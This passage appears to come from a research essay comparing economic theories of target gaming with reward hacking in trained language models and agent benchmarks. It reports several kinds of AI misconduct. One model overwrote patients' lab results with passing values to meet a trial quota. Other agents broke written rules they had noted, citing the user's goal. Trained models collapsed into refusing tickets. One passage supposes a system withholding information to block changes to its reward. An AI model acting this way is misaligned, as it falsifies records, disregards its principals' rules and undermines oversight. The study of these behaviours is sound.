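| They alter records near a threshold | They can change the records, and checks are weak | Only if the policy can affect the records that determine its score |
| They do unpaid work that others expect of them | Norms, blame and conscience | Not from the reward, but perhaps from earlier training |

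**Effort.** A model doesn't tire, but its answers are limited in length, and a change that shortens them may also make them less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that training finds shortcuts because reaching a high reward that way takes less computation than doing the task properly. Ease of learning may therefore play some of the role that the burden of effort plays in the economic models. This supports the prediction that a model will neglect whatever the reward leaves out, but a developer can't use it to calculate how much, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula requires knowing how quickly each task gets more tiring.

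If 4 points were added to every outcome, an adviser might see what had been a loss as a smaller gain. The same change has no effect under GRPO, because the group's average also rises by 4 and every advantage stays the same. The experiments on bonus and penalty wording therefore give no reason to expect an effect on a policy in training.

Soviet managers held back output because a good year brought a higher target. Group normalisation also raises the standard as a model improves, since each output has to beat the group's average. But each update uses only current rewards, so training does not favour holding back. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a more capable system that foresees a change to its reward and withholds information to prevent the change. Such a system would have a reason to hold back, though they call this part of their analysis speculative.

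Findings about people may understate the distortion in a system that lacks social norms. A worker paid for each box she carries will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for breaking it, lose her good name or feel ashamed. A robot that earns a reward for each box and loses nothing for breakage will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need to learn how a community would judge an action and to count its disapproval as a penalty.

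An adviser who reads the desk's formula can think of hiding complaints before she has ever hidden one, whereas a policy learns only from outputs it has produced in training. If a shortcut appears in one output in a million, a run of 1,000 groups of 64 outputs has about a 6% chance of producing it at all. If it appears in one in 10,000, the run should produce it about six times, and training may make it more likely each time. A rare shortcut may therefore be absent from a small experiment but appear in a larger one.

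Che and colleagues' models, which use the same parameters for hard and easy tickets, stopped answering both. This failure would not have been predicted from studies of people, because a human adviser who refuses hard tickets can go on answering easy ones.

### Hiring someone who cares about the poorly measured work

John and colleagues mention giving staff a purpose beyond their pay, a remedy they consider unique to people. The model in *misaligned agents* shows how a company can use such a purpose to correct for a score it can't improve.

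Suppose that a supervisor divides the support desk's week between speed and care. She sees what each week's tickets need, but the firm doesn't. Left to herself, she would spend a share α of the time on speed, and the firm would prefer a share a\*. She dislikes departing from α, and the firm bears a cost when she departs from a\*. The firm pays her for measured results on both tasks. When all results vary equally and have a standard deviation of 1, the best supervisor for the firm has

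$$\alpha = a^* + \frac{\rho_2-\rho_1}{3c+k}$$

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between measured and true results for speed and for care, and c and k are the strengths of the supervisor's dislike and the firm's dislike. If the firm measures speed better than care, ρ₁ is larger than ρ₂, and the firm should hire someone who values care more than the firm does.

Suppose the firm prefers an even split, the correlations are 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for care, and c and k are both 1. Under the best pay scheme for her, a supervisor who shares the firm's preference would spend an average of 63% of the time on speed. The best supervisor would spend only 30% on speed if left to herself, but her pay raises the average to 50%. The firm can also pay her a higher rate for speed (0.35 instead of 0.32), which makes her more responsive to what she sees each week.

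The result depends on the supervisor's private information. If she knew nothing useful that the firm didn't, the firm would hire someone who shared its preference and pay no bonus. It would also hire such a person if its measures were perfect or worthless.

A model's earlier training might be analogous to the supervisor's preference, but *misaligned agents* is about managers and does not test this analogy on AI systems. The starting policy would correspond to α, and β would correspond to c. The model's private information would be the details of each prompt, which the developer doesn't know when writing a single reward for all prompts.

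The standard objective with a KL term allows a simple calculation. If a model chooses between two replies and one earns Δ more reward, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of that reply by

$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose a flawed reward gives a hasty reply 0.2 points more than a careful one, and β is 0.1. The odds of the hasty reply rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that started with an even split would give the careful reply 12% of the time, while one that started by giving it 88% of the time would drop to 50%. In this case, earlier training to be careful offsets the flaw. With β at 0.04, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and the model that started at 88% drops to 5%.

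The analogy is weakest in how incentives affect the preference itself. Pay changes what the supervisor does but not the supervisor's preference, α, while training changes the same parameters that hold the model's earlier habits. A KL term with a fixed reference keeps pulling the model back towards those habits. If the developer replaces the reference with the current policy at each round, as in *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative variant, the term instead pulls the model towards its behaviour at the start of that round. Even a fixed reference does not always preserve the earlier habits, as the collapse into refusal showed.

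A developer could test the analogy by giving one of two copies of a model extra training in careful replies, then training both on the same flawed reward. If the extra training works like the supervisor's preference, the copy that received it should still be more careful than the other when both have reached the same level of reward.

### Language-model agents under targets

Some researchers have tested finished models by giving them a target that conflicts with a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent works with files and commands on a simulated computer. The prompts set out the agent's role, the rules it must respect and a key performance indicator, such as a quota.

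In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial, which will be cancelled unless it invites at least 50 eligible patients a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database meet the limit on a laboratory test. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated the other 25 patients' results as data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them with passing values. Chinese provinces that exceeded their ceilings on accidental deaths had a similar reason to change the figures.

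Li and colleagues tested 12 models. A panel of other language models graded each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median grade of 3 or more counted as a violation. Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of at least 25%. The researchers later asked the models to judge their own violations, and each model with violations classified between 61% and 96% of them as unethical.

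Each scenario had two versions: in one, the agent was told to ensure the result, and in the other, it was only told what depended on the result. Where both runs finished, the violation rate was 34% with the direct order and 29% without it. The setting seemed to matter more. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical task, models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

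No person checked the grades behind these rates, and the scenarios are artificial and contain deliberate loopholes. Both versions state a target, so comparing them can't show how often the models would have broken the rules without one.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without added pressure to finish a task. Its 97 scenarios were set in seven simulated organisations, such as a payments company and a university. In each scenario, the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document. In half of the runs with a rule, the agent also had instructions to see the task through, and a program sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

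The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models. A program detected violations by checking whether the protected item had changed, so the rates don't depend on another model's judgement.

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure increased violations in both cases, but the position of the rule mattered more. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the difference, because in 98.3% of the runs where agents under pressure broke a rule in a document, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason.

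A rule in a company document is like the unwritten terms that protect the vase, because the person who assigns the task doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to recognise such norms and to count breaking them against an action. Many of these models recognised the rules but didn't reliably give weight to breaking them, though GLM 5.3 broke rules in documents only 1.0% of the time under pressure.

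The pressure in Lee and colleagues' experiment was to finish a task, not to raise a composite score. Neither benchmark deducted points from the agent for falling short, so neither tests the theory of penalties. Both benchmarks also put agents in situations where the target and the rule conflict, so the rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

### Reading about a target and training on one

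In both benchmarks, the model's parameters stay fixed while it reads about a goal in its prompt. Its behaviour comes from earlier training, which may have rewarded following instructions or completing tasks. But when a model is trained on a score, the habits it acquires can persist in tasks whose prompts don't mention the score.

The prompted agents are in some ways closer to laboratory participants, who also read the rules before they act. But unlike participants, who lose money by missing a target, a prompted model loses nothing. It may break a rule because it has learned to put the user's request first, or because it was trained on many accounts of people who falsified figures to meet a quota. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may reproduce deception found in human data. Prompted agents could therefore resemble employees through imitation, without weighing gains and losses as the economic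 models assume.

To separate the effects of training and instructions, a developer could train one copy of a model on the score, leave another unchanged, and test each with and without the target stated in the prompt. If the prompt didn't mention the target and only the trained copy showed distortion, the distortion would come from training. If distortion appeared only when the prompt stated the target, it would reflect how the model responds to instructions.

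### The same rule for people and a policy

Neither benchmark has a human comparison group, and the training experiments did not test people under the same reward. A direct comparison would apply the same composite rule to people and models on the same task. Customer-support tickets would suit this comparison because both can answer them and an independent reviewer can check the answers.

People and trained policies would both work under the support desk's rule, with the weight on care either correct or halved and λ set to 1 or 3. A third group of untrained models would be given the formula in their prompts, to separate the effect of reading the rule from the effect of being trained on it.

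People and models find different tickets hard, so comparing how many each refuses would be misleading. The experimenters would need to estimate each group's chance of success, for example by having both answer similar tickets without the option to refuse. They could then find the chance of success below which each group refuses.

With the right weights and a penalty of λ = 3, if only the expected score matters, both people and trained policies should refuse tickets they have less than a 75% chance of getting right. Loss-averse people might refuse those below 86%. A policy trained with group normalisation might accept tickets with only a 60% chance when it rarely answers. A policy that refused tickets it had a 95% chance of getting right would be showing the effect of shared parameters.

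The people and the policies would also have to learn the rule in comparable ways. A policy learns only from its scores, so half of the human participants could receive only their points after each ticket and have to work out what earns them. The experimenters would need several training runs for the policies under each combination, because Rombach and colleagues got noticeably different results from two versions of the same reward.
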